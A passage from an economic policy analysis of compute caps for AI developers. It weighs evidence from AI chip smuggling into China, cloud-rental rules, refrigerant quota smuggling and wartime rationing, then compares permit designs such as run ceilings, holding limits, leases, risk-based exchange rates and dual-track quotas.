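No government has limited compute in a way that tests whether a ban on trading drives developers to hide more of it. The nearest evidence comes from American controls on chip exports, wartime ration coupons and caps on refrigerant gases. These cases give strong evidence that scarcity attracts smugglers, but much less evidence that trading would deter them. Companies could trade their quotas under the refrigerant caps, but smugglers still brought in large amounts of gas.

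### How many AI chips reached China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much compute has been smuggled into China. For the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege left lawful supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up for undetected diversion and got about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers in restricted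 chips by how many each sells in a year, added chips that bypass dealers, and got about 700,000.

The export-side estimate depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. Epoch AI's figures imply that the allegations total roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents after discounting. Epoch AI considers detection rates of both 10% and 80% possible. The true total would be about 1.3 million at 10% and about 165,000 at 80%.

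Two cases make up about nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The prosecutors specify in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers arrived there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. If the missing chips were in lawful use, the alleged total would fall by about two fifths.

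Earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and an analyst at ChinaTalk. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, following Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
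| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI relied on CNAS for its 2024 dealer count and most of its assumptions about sales per dealer. Some of the underlying evidence is thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

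Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds, because buyers were getting newer and faster chips.

Trade records provide a separate check on the smuggling estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's price of roughly $18,000 each. This gap is consistent with the estimates but doesn't confirm them, because two countries' records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods in transit.

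AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. This second-hand figure is the best one that may extend into 2026. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. That total is within Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 but well above its central estimate.

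### What buyers paid and what smugglers risked

Data on black-market prices come from a few deals that brokers described to reporters. In one, about 2,000 chips that would have cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, or about $26,500 more per chip. In another, 4,800 chips that would have cost $180 million sold for $230 million, or about $10,400 more per chip. Epoch AI suggests that black-market prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

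The extra money buyers pay for a smuggled chip has to cover the smuggler's costs, risk and profit, so enforcement has at most roughly doubled the price of a chip. It has not made chips hard to find. Dealers advertised them openly on Chinese social media in 2025, and one distributor compared the trade to a seafood market with "no shortage", according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

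If investigators caught a quarter of smuggled chips, a penalty of four times the smuggler's profit would be enough to deter smuggling. Even if the whole $26,500 were profit, the penalty would be $106,000 per chip. But investigators often discover a shipment long after the chips have arrived. The penalties also fall mostly on middlemen, since selling controlled chips is legal inside China and American courts can't reach most of the developers that use them.

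By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* describes a December 2025 case involving at least $160 million of chips, in which the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty. A Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of chips faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

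The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Yet a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the department's permission. In November 2026 the government confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a developer can get most of the benefit from a smuggled chip before a case like this ends.

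It is too early to tell whether the prosecutions have reduced smuggling. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced it, but its estimates stop at the end of 2025.

### Renting chips that a company could not buy

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, and this seemed to be legal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its rules have forbidden some of these rentals since 2023.

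ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. Those rented chips were equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, though the smuggling figure is almost a year older. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of China's total compute was much higher in April, at more than a third, when it used an earlier model.

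The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026, which has a threshold of about 760 H100s, closes much of this route. The threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single sites, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading its work across several linked sites. If a data centre won't provide enough information about who its customers are, the chip seller must assume it needs a licence.

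The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator needs permission if it starts using them to give Chinese companies more compute than the threshold allows, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent compute there.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some companies had pulled back earlier, including Oracle, which cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent at the start of November after American officials expressed concern.

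ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. One weakness is the exemption for compute used only in commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. A data centre could probably run an AI model on the same chips, so inspectors would have to check what each job was for. To discourage governments from tolerating evasion, BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that do, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

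Renting let Chinese developers get compute without smuggling chips, and buying a permit would do the same. If they can no longer rent, each smuggled chip should become more valuable to them, and smuggling should increase if enforcement stays the same.

### Why chip smuggling is not a test of rations

Export controls give Chinese developers a quota close to zero for the best chips. The January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), left out newer chips such as the B200. Smuggling under these rules is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a ration of, say, 80% of what they want, because the next unit is worth more to a developer with a smaller quota. In the earlier example, it is worth $40 million to the large developer at a quota of zero and $30 million at a quota of ten.

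The amount of unmet demand shows how far the controls are from an ordinary ration. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The two companies probably sought more chips lawfully than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

Unlike American officials, a domestic regulator could also fine the developer that used the chips, suspend its quota or cut off its power. But a developer hiding chips in its own country wouldn't have to get them across a border.

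### Refrigerants with tradable quotas

CFCs are gases that companies used in refrigerators and car air conditioners until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The United States capped production and imports from 1989 and gave companies tradable allowances based on their past output. By 1994 the cap had fallen to 25% of the starting level, and in 1996 it fell to zero for nearly all uses.

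Smuggling grew quickly in the years around the final cut. A common estimate is that up to 10,000 tonnes a year entered the United States illegally in the mid-1990s. The UN Environment Programme estimated that illegal trade made up 10 to 20% of the world's trade in ozone-depleting chemicals in 1995. These figures are rough, but court cases and seizures leave little doubt that the trade was large.

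Smugglers made much of their profit by avoiding tax. In 1995 the United States taxed the most common CFC at $5.35 a pound, several times what the gas cost in countries that still produced it. The tax on 10,000 tonnes a year comes to about $118 million. Millions of American cars still needed the gas, and converting them was expensive. Smuggling later declined as prosecutions increased and older cars went out of use, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

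Trading could not have relieved the shortage after 1996, because there were almost no new allowances to trade. The EU's cap on HFCs is a better comparison. These gases replaced CFCs and don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The EU began capping them in 2015, giving established companies most of the quota based on their past sales and letting them transfer it.

Smuggling of HFCs attracted little attention while the cap was loose. In 2018 the cap fell from 93% to 63% of the starting level, and the prices of common refrigerants rose to several times their earlier level. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that HFCs with the warming effect of 16.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide reached the market illegally that year, about 16% of the quota. Chemical manufacturers put the figure as high as 34 million tonnes, about a third of the quota.

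Both figures rely on mismatches in official records, as Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade does. The manufacturers also stood to gain from a high estimate, since smuggled gas competed with theirs. But even the lower figure amounts to serious smuggling in a market where established companies could lawfully buy quota from each other.

Quota trading didn't prevent HFC smuggling into the EU because it only evens out the value of quota among companies under the cap. It can't remove the gap between high prices inside the EU and low prices outside. HFC prices in the EU later fell from their peak, and smuggling was probably one reason, just as hidden compute would hold down the price of a permit.

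### Why the American HFC cap seems to have leaked less

The United States began capping HFCs in 2022 and also lets companies trade their allowances, though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deducts an extra 5% from the seller's account on most transfers. In about the first ten months, officials blocked illegal shipments with the warming effect of about 889,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 0.3% of the year's cap, but it includes only the shipments they caught, while the European estimates are meant to measure what got through.

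| | US CFCs, 1994–95 | EU HFCs, 2018 | US HFCs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, as a share of the starting level | 25% | 63% | 90% |
| Could companies trade quotas? | Yes | Established companies could | Yes, with a deduction |
| Check at the border | Weak at first | Often no check against the importer's remaining quota | Advance notice, then a check against allowances |
| Evidence of illegal trade | Up to 10,000 tonnes a year | 16% to a third of the quota | Blocked shipments equal to 0.3% of the cap |

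Differences in border checks probably explain part of the gap between Europe and the United States. European authorities mostly compared each company's imports with its quota after the year ended, so customs officers often couldn't tell whether a shipment was within the quota. American importers have to report shipments before they arrive, and the EPA can take allowances away from companies that break the rules. But American checks are weaker than the EPA planned, because in 2023 a court struck down its system for tracking individual gas cylinders.

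The EU also made it easy to obtain quota under false pretences. It reserved part of the total for newcomers and divided this equally among them, so anyone could get a larger share by registering several companies. More than a thousand newcomers signed up, and the EU later had to treat companies with the same owner as one. Equal compute rations would create the same incentive to register extra companies.

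American smugglers also had less to gain in 2022. The cap had fallen by only 10%, and importers had stocked up before it began, so the gas was less scarce than it was in Europe in 2018. The comparison became fairer in 2024, when the American cap fell to 60% of the baseline. But seizure counts can't settle it, because officials seize more both when smuggling increases and when they inspect more carefully.

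Penalties varied widely across Europe. A 2024 law now requires every member state to set a maximum fine of at least five times the value of the gas. Suppose a smuggler buys a canister for €10 and can sell it in the EU for €50. A smuggler who is caught loses the canister and is fined €250, so smuggling loses money on average once officials catch more than 13% of canisters. If the EU price were only €20 and the fine €100, they would need to catch just over 8%. A tighter cap raises the price, so it needs better enforcement even when fines rise with the price.

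### Black markets in wartime coupons

During the Second World War, Americans needed coupons as well as money to buy petrol, meat, sugar and other goods, and could not legally sell the coupons. Officials estimated in 1944 that about 2.5 million gallons of petrol a day, roughly 5% of civilian use, went through the black market. The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who had worked for the rationing agency, reported that the government punished about one in fifteen American businesses for serious violations of its price and rationing rules.

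These figures can't show how much cheating the ban on selling coupons caused. Many of the businesses Clinard counted had charged more than the legal maximum price, which they might have done even if coupon sales had been legal. The petrol estimate combines two offences. A driver who bought a neighbour's unused coupon broke the ban on transfers without adding to the total petrol used, while a driver who bought a forged coupon did add to it.

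Britain had a similar trade in clothing coupons. Some poor families sold theirs illegally because they couldn't afford the clothes, as the poor household in Weitzman's model sells its ration tickets. Allowing resale would have made these sales legal, but it wouldn't have stopped people from forging or stealing coupons.

British petrol rationing supports the earlier point that a ban on transfers can make cheating easier to spot. In 1948 the government had commercial petrol dyed red, and private motorists caught with it could lose their driving licences. An inspector only had to look in the tank, because private motorists had no lawful way to buy commercial petrol. If they had been able to buy it from businesses, the inspector would also have had to check their paperwork.

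The American metal coupons offer little evidence either way, because so many were going unused by late 1943 that few manufacturers would have had much reason to forge them.

### Would trade have kept the smugglers away?

The best hint that lawful purchases reduce smuggling comes from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth by the time the United States restricted it in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI.

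This is weak evidence for permits. The Chinese government soon restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether smuggling recovered. The smuggled chips were often better than the H20, so some buyers would have wanted them even with the H20 legally available. Lifting the US restriction also gave Chinese developers more compute in total, which trading permits under a fixed cap would not do.

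There is good evidence that developers will pay well above the lawful price when they want much more compute than their quota allows. The evasion argument also claims that trade would reduce evasion, but this rests mainly on theory and the student experiments. No government has applied both tradable and non-tradable quotas to the same good with the same cap and penalties. Europe's experience with HFCs also rules out the stronger claim that tradable quotas make smuggling a minor problem.

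Where smugglers can get chips may matter more than whether quotas are tradable. CFC and HFC smugglers bought gas from countries where factories could still produce it, and chip smugglers exploit lawful sales to the rest of the world. A compute cap in only one country would let smugglers do the same. If a cap covered every country and every advanced chip factory, smugglers would have to take chips from someone else's quota, and the quota holder would have a reason to report the loss unless they had sold the chips themselves.

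## Rules between free trade and no trade

A government that caps compute can allow trade in permits but restrict it. It could limit how much one company may hold, allow leases but not sales, or make each permit worth less to a careless developer. Which rules make sense depends largely on whether it matters where the compute is.

### One run of 60 units or ten runs of 10

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a company emits it, so a carbon regulator can mostly ignore who ends up with the permits. Compute may be different. Suppose ten developers have 10 units each for the year. Without trade, none of them can do a training run larger than 10 units that year. If trades leave one developer with 60, it can use all 60 in a single run, although the total is still 100.

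How much this matters depends on how a run's risk grows with its size. The table gives the total risk from all runs under three assumptions about this growth, where x is the number of units in a run. After the trades, the other nine developers have about 4.4 units each.

| Risk from a run of x units | Ten runs of 10 | One run of 60 and nine of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 100 |
| x² | 1,000 | 3,778 |
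| √x | 31.6 | 26.7 |

The top row fits energy use, where only the total matters. The middle row fits the worry that larger runs produce more capable and therefore more dangerous models, the reasoning behind thresholds like those of Scher and colleagues. The bottom row fits the case where most of the danger comes from a developer being able to train a usable model at all, so trade reduces the danger by shrinking the smaller runs. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, but nobody has measured how risk rises with size, so choosing between the rows requires judgement.

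Air pollution regulators have faced the same problem. RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, let inland sites buy permits from coastal ones but not the reverse, because the sea breeze carries coastal pollution inland.

A ban on trading wouldn't limit training runs to 10 units for long. A developer could reach 60 units without buying any by training one model for six years, or by saving six years of permits if the rules allowed it. Bornstein and Bedi would allow this kind of saving for permits to run models.

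### A ceiling on each run

With a ceiling of 10 units per run, a developer that bought 60 could do six runs of 10 or use the compute to serve customers, but it couldn't do one run of 60. If risk grows with the square of a run's size, the total risk would be 778, lower than before the trades. A ceiling therefore prevents the large run but still lets a developer sell compute to a rival with more customers.

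The ceiling's main drawback is the loss of whatever larger models could have done. If a run's benefit also grows with the square of its size, 60 units produce a benefit of 3,600 in one run but only 600 when split equally among six. The ceiling would also give developers much less reason to gather permits for training, which would reduce concentration.

The regulator would have to define a run carefully. Otherwise, a developer could train a model with 10 units, use it as the starting point for another 10, and repeat this until the model had received 60. To prevent this, the regulator has to apply the ceiling to all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, including any used to generate training data. A fixed ceiling would also allow more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, the regulator has to halve the ceiling every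 year to hold capability steady.

A ceiling on training doesn't limit how many copies of a model a developer can run. A developer with 60 units can run six times as many copies as one with 10, and they could all be working on the next model. A government worried about this would also need to limit research compute, perhaps with something like the 20% share Kokotajlo suggests.

### Limits on what one company may hold

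A holding limit addresses concentration directly. In the earlier example with developers A, B and C, a cap of 30 units and free trade leave A with 16, B with 10 and C with 4. If no company may hold more than 14, A has to stop buying at 14, which lowers the permit price from $6 million to $5 million, and B and C end up with 11 and 5.

If everyone starts with 10 permits, the limit makes C $5.5 million worse off. C sells five permits for $25 million instead of six for $36 million, and the extra permit it keeps is worth only $5.5 million to it. A government that wants small developers to have more money should therefore be wary of limiting the buyer that would pay them most.

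It also makes covert acquisition more tempting than free trade does. At the limit, one more unit is worth $8 million to A, compared with $6 million under free trade and $12 million under a ban on trade.

Companies can evade holding limits through minority stakes, as in Icelandic fishing, or by leasing compute that another company officially holds. The limit therefore has to cover the compute a company controls as well as the permits in its name. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 28% of the five leading developers' compute and Google DeepMind has 26%, so setting the limit at 25% would immediately bind both.

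Plan A has no such limit, but it predicts that compute will stay spread out. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario has about ten AI companies in 2035 with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. If the ten include the leader, it can have at most 31% of their combined compute. A holding limit of a third would then not constrain any company if the prediction came true, and would prevent one company from holding too much if it didn't.

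Governments can also review transfers one at a time. Under Plan A, companies need government permission to resell chips, but they can freely trade the permits to build them. Case-by-case review lets officials block a dangerous purchase without setting a numerical limit in advance. However, large companies can lobby those officials, and the American phone industry kept consolidating under a similar system.

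### Reserved shares

A regulator could reserve some permits for universities, safety institutes and small companies, and forbid their sale to anyone outside these groups. This guarantees the groups some compute but leaves less for everyone else. If the regulator reserved 3 of the 30 permits, the price of the other 27 would rise from $6 million to $7 million, and A, B and C would hold 15, 9 and 3 permits. A's share of the compute outside the reserve would rise from 53% to 56%. So a reserve can make the commercial market slightly more concentrated, and the higher price gives commercial developers more reason to hide compute.

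Dish's two small bidders showed how a large company can gain access to a reserve through others. An AI company could do this more subtly by paying for a university's research and then using the resulting model. The regulator could make such an arrangement less valuable to the sponsor by requiring users of the reserve to publish their results. It could also offer unused reserved compute to everyone on short leases.

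### Leases without sales

If developers may lease permits for a year but never sell them, C can lease six permits to A for $36 million, then decide a year later whether to take them back. A can lawfully get more compute, so the rule reduces covert acquisition as much as free trade does. It also prevents A from building up a permanent holding.

Leasing permits concentrates this year's compute just as much as selling them would. The faster the leader pulls ahead, the less C's right to take back its permits is worth. A fishing company that leased out its quota for a year could return to a similar industry, but an AI developer might have fallen too far behind to use its compute well, and would keep leasing it out.

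Long or automatically renewed leases are effectively sales. A regulator could limit leases to one year and require developers to use a minimum share of their own permits. However, a training project that lasts longer than a year could then lose its compute halfway through.

### Permits that expire if unused

Expiry mainly addresses hoarding. An incumbent that buys permits just to keep them from a rival would have to use them or lose them. It could run pointless jobs, which would be cheap if it already had the chips installed. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 100,000 H100s costs about $98 million a year. But an incumbent that had planned to leave the permits idle might not have the chips. Buying 100,000 of them at today's price of about $40,000 each would cost about $4 billion, and an incumbent that spent that much would probably do something useful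 with them.

An expiry rule can make developers less careful, because a developer that stops training to investigate a safety problem could lose its permits. The regulator could suspend the deadline during such a pause, but developers that wanted to hoard permits would then have a reason to announce pauses. Letting developers save unused permits, as Bornstein and Bedi propose, removes the pressure to rush but allows much larger runs later, so a limit on the compute used in each run would be more important under their rule.

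### Selling only to the regulator

A regulator could be the only lawful buyer of unwanted quota. C might sell six permits back at a set price, and the regulator could cancel them, give them to small developers or auction them. Because C can't choose who gets its permits, it can't make a deal with A to keep them from B.

This rule lets the government decide how much concentration to accept each time it reissues permits. It reduces covert acquisition only if the developers that most want compute can get some of the returned permits. If the regulator gives all of them to small developers, another unit is still worth $12 million to A, and A still cannot lawfully buy one.

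The government's buying price is also hard to set. If it's too low, developers will leave permits unused or transfer them covertly. If it's high, companies that never intended to train a model will apply for permits in order to sell them back, and the government would be paying them not to use compute they wouldn't have used anyway.

### Exchange rates that depend on risk

Under an exchange rate, a permit covers less compute for a developer whose work officials consider riskier, as with Christoph's risk multiplier. Suppose two developers share 30 permits, and the next unit of compute is worth 30 − x million dollars to a developer that already has x units. One developer is careful and needs one permit per unit, while the other is careless and needs two.

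If P is the permit price in millions of dollars, the careful developer buys x units of compute, where 30 − x = P, and the careless one buys y units, where 30 − y = 2P. Together they use all the permits, so x + 2y = 30, which gives P = 12, x = 18 and y = 6.

| | One permit per unit for both | Two per unit for the careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price | $15 million | $12 million |
| Careful developer's compute | 15 | 18 |
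| Careless developer's compute | 15 | 6 |
| Total compute | 30 | 24 |

If each developer starts with 15 free permits, the higher rate costs the careless developer $139.5 million. At the ordinary rate its compute is worth $337.5 million, but at the higher rate it has only $162 million worth of compute and $36 million from selling three permits. It would therefore spend up to $139.5 million to get the ordinary rate, whether by adding safeguards or by obtaining a favourable assessment without them. If the careless developer improved, permits would become more expensive and its careful rival would lose $4.5 million. The rival therefore has a reason to dispute any improvement.

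The exchange rate also gives the developer that officials trust least a stronger incentive to cheat. One more unit is worth $24 million to the careless developer at the higher rate and $15 million at the ordinary rate. A regulator that introduces risk-based rates should therefore inspect poorly rated developers more closely or penalise them more heavily.

The rate has to apply to the permits a developer surrenders, not those it receives at the start. Cutting a careless developer's fixed free allowance would make it poorer, but the developer would still use just as much compute if the market were competitive and it could raise money.

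A careless developer could also pay a careful one to buy permits at the favourable rate and train a model on its behalf. The rate should therefore depend on who directs the run and who keeps the model. Officials should set it when the run takes place, because a developer could drop its safeguards after an early assessment.

An exchange rate can also replace a fixed ceiling on run size. Suppose a run of x units needs x²/10 permits. A run of 10 then needs 10 permits, a run of 20 needs 40 and a run of 60 needs 360. If only 100 permits exist, the largest possible run is about 32 units. A developer with a very good use for a run of 20 could do it, but would have to buy as many permits as four runs of 10 need. If risk grows with the square of size, total risk is the same however the permits are divided among runs. If it grows faster, this rate requires too few permits for large runs.

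All these rates require officials to judge a model's risk before it exists. Bornstein and Bedi also list other incentives, including a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model has caused no safety problems after a set time. A deposit is tied to actual outcomes, but it favours developers with cheap finance, and no company could deposit enough to cover a catastrophe.

### Fixed quotas with a free market beyond them

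China combined rations and markets during its 1980s economic reforms. Under the dual-track system, a steelworks had to deliver a fixed amount of steel at a low plan price, and certain factories had the right to buy a fixed amount at that price. Producers could sell anything beyond the plan at market prices.

Lau, Qian and Roland argue in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that a dual-track reform can make the economy efficient without leaving anyone worse off. Suppose a factory has a quota of 100 tonnes of steel at 600 yuan a tonne, while the market price is 1,200. The quota saves it 60,000 yuan, and the reform lets it keep that saving. But the factory pays the market price for any steel beyond the quota, so it buys more only if the extra steel is worth at least 1,200 yuan a tonne to it.

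Whether the factory can resell its quota also affects who uses the steel. If the last 20 tonnes are worth only 800 yuan a tonne to the factory, it will still use them when resale is banned. When resale is legal, it will sell them for 1,200 yuan a tonne and be 8,000 yuan better off, and the steel will go to someone with a better use for it.

Lau and colleagues require the original plan to be feasible and the state to keep enforcing it. Without enforcement, a steelworks would divert planned steel to the market, and factories that relied on the plan would go short. In practice, Chinese officials and their associates often bought goods at plan prices and resold them at market prices, and anger about this profiteering contributed to the protests of 1989.

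Che and Facchini (2007), in *Dual track reforms*, are more cautious about using the method elsewhere. They find that where government control is already incomplete, firms can profit by rearranging their contracts over time, which may waste resources or hurt people the plan was meant to protect. They conclude that dual-track reform remains appealing only where the government had controlled both prices and quantities. No government currently controls the price or quantity of compute for its domestic AI developers. If one announced that guaranteed quotas would depend on existing contracts, developers could sign extra contracts before the rule took effect.

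China's market track could grow because factories produced more steel, but under a fixed compute cap, tradable compute has to come out of the same total as the guaranteed quotas. Suppose A, B and C each receive 10 permits and may each sell at most three. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming units are divisible.

| Rule | Units for A, B and C | Highest value of one more unit to any developer | Total gain from trade |
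|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10, 10, 10 | $12 million | None |
| Seven permits each that cannot be sold | 14.5, 8.5, 7 | $7.5 million | $29.25 million |
| No company may hold more than 14 | 14, 11, 5 | $8 million | $33 million |
| Free trade | 16, 10, 4 | $6 million | $36 million |

Although 70% of the permits aren't for sale, the developers get 81% of the possible gain from trade. The earliest trades are the most valuable because they move compute from a developer with little use for it to one with a lot of use for it. C keeps 7 units instead of 4, and the temptation to hide compute falls most of the way to its level under free trade. This makes the dual-track rule look like a good compromise, but the figures depend on each extra unit being worth less than the one before. With strong economies of scale, the last trades might be the most valuable.

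A guarantee also matters less over time if the cap grows quickly. Suppose a government gave out Plan A's 5 billion American H100-equivalents as fixed rations in 2032 and auctioned all later growth. At the scenario's growth rate, the rations would cover a quarter of the total in 2033 and about 6% in 2034. To protect small developers for longer, the guarantee would have to grow too.

### Petrol coupons that drivers could sell

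The United States came close to adopting tradable rations for petrol after oil supplies from Iran were cut in 1979. Congress found in *Public Law 96-102* (1979) that a standby plan should spread the burden of a shortage among everyone as far as practicable. In response, the Department of Energy produced the *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980). The president could normally have used it only if fuel supplies fell, or seemed likely to fall, 20% short of normal demand for at least 30 days.

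The government would have posted ration cheques to the owners of registered vehicles, who could exchange them for coupons. Within a state, every car would have entitled its owner to the same number, a motorcycle to a quarter as many and a moped to a tenth. Businesses would have received more, based on their past use, and farms, emergency services and other priority users still more. Drivers would have handed over coupons along with money at the pump. To restock, petrol stations would have passed the cancelled coupons, or cheques for them, to their suppliers, and so on up to the refiners, which would have had to account to the government for every gallon.

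Drivers could lawfully sell any coupons they didn't need. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted that the department was willing to tolerate this "white market". The department didn't intend to regulate it but kept the power to do so. It could also sell coupons to get trading started, and later buy or sell them to keep their number in line with the supply of petrol.

Suppose the controlled price of petrol had been $1.20 a gallon but buyers would have paid $2 for the amount available. A coupon would then have sold for 80 cents, and a driver with coupons for 40 gallons who needed only 30 could have sold the rest for $8. Another gallon would have cost every driver $2, made up of $1.20 for the petrol and 80 cents for a coupon that the driver had either bought or could have sold. Drivers would have had as much reason to save petrol as at a market price of $2, but they, rather than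 the oil companies, would have received the scarcity rent. *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan. Regulatory analysis* also examined how money would move from firms to households if firms bought households' spare coupons.

The plan included reserves for people who did badly under the formula. States would have distributed theirs mainly to relieve hardship, and a national reserve would have covered disasters and other emergencies. A compute regulator could likewise keep a small reserve for urgent needs, such as a hospital's or a safety team's, instead of trying to foresee every case in the main formula.

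Officials estimated in early 1980 that errors in state vehicle records would leave 15 to 20 million vehicle owners without cheques and send cheques to 10 to 15 million people who had no right to them. Earlier versions of the plan had used simpler rules and left the market to smooth out any unfairness, but the plan became more complicated as more groups won priority treatment. A regulator overseeing a few dozen AI developers would have far fewer addresses to check, but it would face the same lobbying for special treatment.

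Officials also worried that petrol stations would resell used coupons rather than cancel them, since a coupon could be worth more than the profit on the petrol. Cloud companies that collected permits from their customers would have the same temptation. An electronic register that cancelled each permit as it was used would make reselling used permits much harder.

The plan shows that officials were willing to combine rations with legal resale for a good that almost everyone used. But the government never put it into effect, so it can't show how much cheating resale would have prevented.

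### A share of compute for everyone

On a 2024 podcast, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that everyone might receive a slice of the compute behind a future AI model. People could use their slice, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. The idea resembles the petrol plan, but far fewer people have a use for raw compute than for petrol.

The world's AI compute in January 2026, divided equally among about 8.2 billion people, came to roughly 16 hours a year on one H100 each. At $3 an hour, each share would be worth about $48 a year. A developer that wanted 100,000 H100s for a year would have to buy the shares of about 55 million people. Intermediaries would probably collect the shares and sell them in bulk, and the compute would end up with much the same developers as if it had been auctioned.

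If people may sell their shares freely, Altman's proposal mostly distributes money. Sah's theory suggests that this could still help the poor a lot, but Plan A's cash dividend would do so with less paperwork. The best reason to hand out compute instead of cash would be to give people some control over AI.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for sharing wealth in an economy where AI can do most human work. A cash income gives people little control over the machines that produce it, a public investment fund gives them more, and shares of their own can give them more still. The paper mentions three reasons why a government might give people capital instead of cash. People might save too little or invest badly, a small group that controlled most capital might gain too much power over everyone else, and the state might be able to manage capital more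 cheaply. But people who sell their shares give up control, so the argument about concentrated power supports limits on selling.

At the far end of the range, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a device that can shut down some of the machines, so that people could withhold capital much as workers withhold labour in a strike. A weaker version would let people lease out their compute shares for only one year at a time. They could then refuse to renew the lease of a developer they distrusted, but this would matter only if millions of them refused together.

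*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also points out that a fixed cash payment becomes less important as the economy grows, and that owners of capital would lobby against raising it in line with their profits, whereas a share of capital grows automatically. A fixed percentage of all compute would also grow automatically, though a fixed number of hours would not.

The paper also cites economist John Roemer's 1994 proposal for an economy in which citizens held coupons that they could exchange for shares in companies or mutual funds, but not for cash. A compute version might let people choose which developer or charity used their share of the quota and receive a yearly payment, without letting them sell it permanently. Developers would compete for people's quota shares by offering rewards such as free subscriptions, and a large enough reward given in advance would amount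 to a sale.

### Trade between countries and trade within them

Under an international cap, whether companies can trade permits within a country is a separate question from whether permits can move between countries, because a government could allow the first without the second. Suppose companies A and B are in country X, which has 20 permits, and company C is in country Y, which has 10. If companies can't trade, each government divides its permits equally among its own companies.

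| Trade allowed | Units for A, B and C | Value of one more unit to A, B and C | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | $12 million, $6 million, nothing | None |
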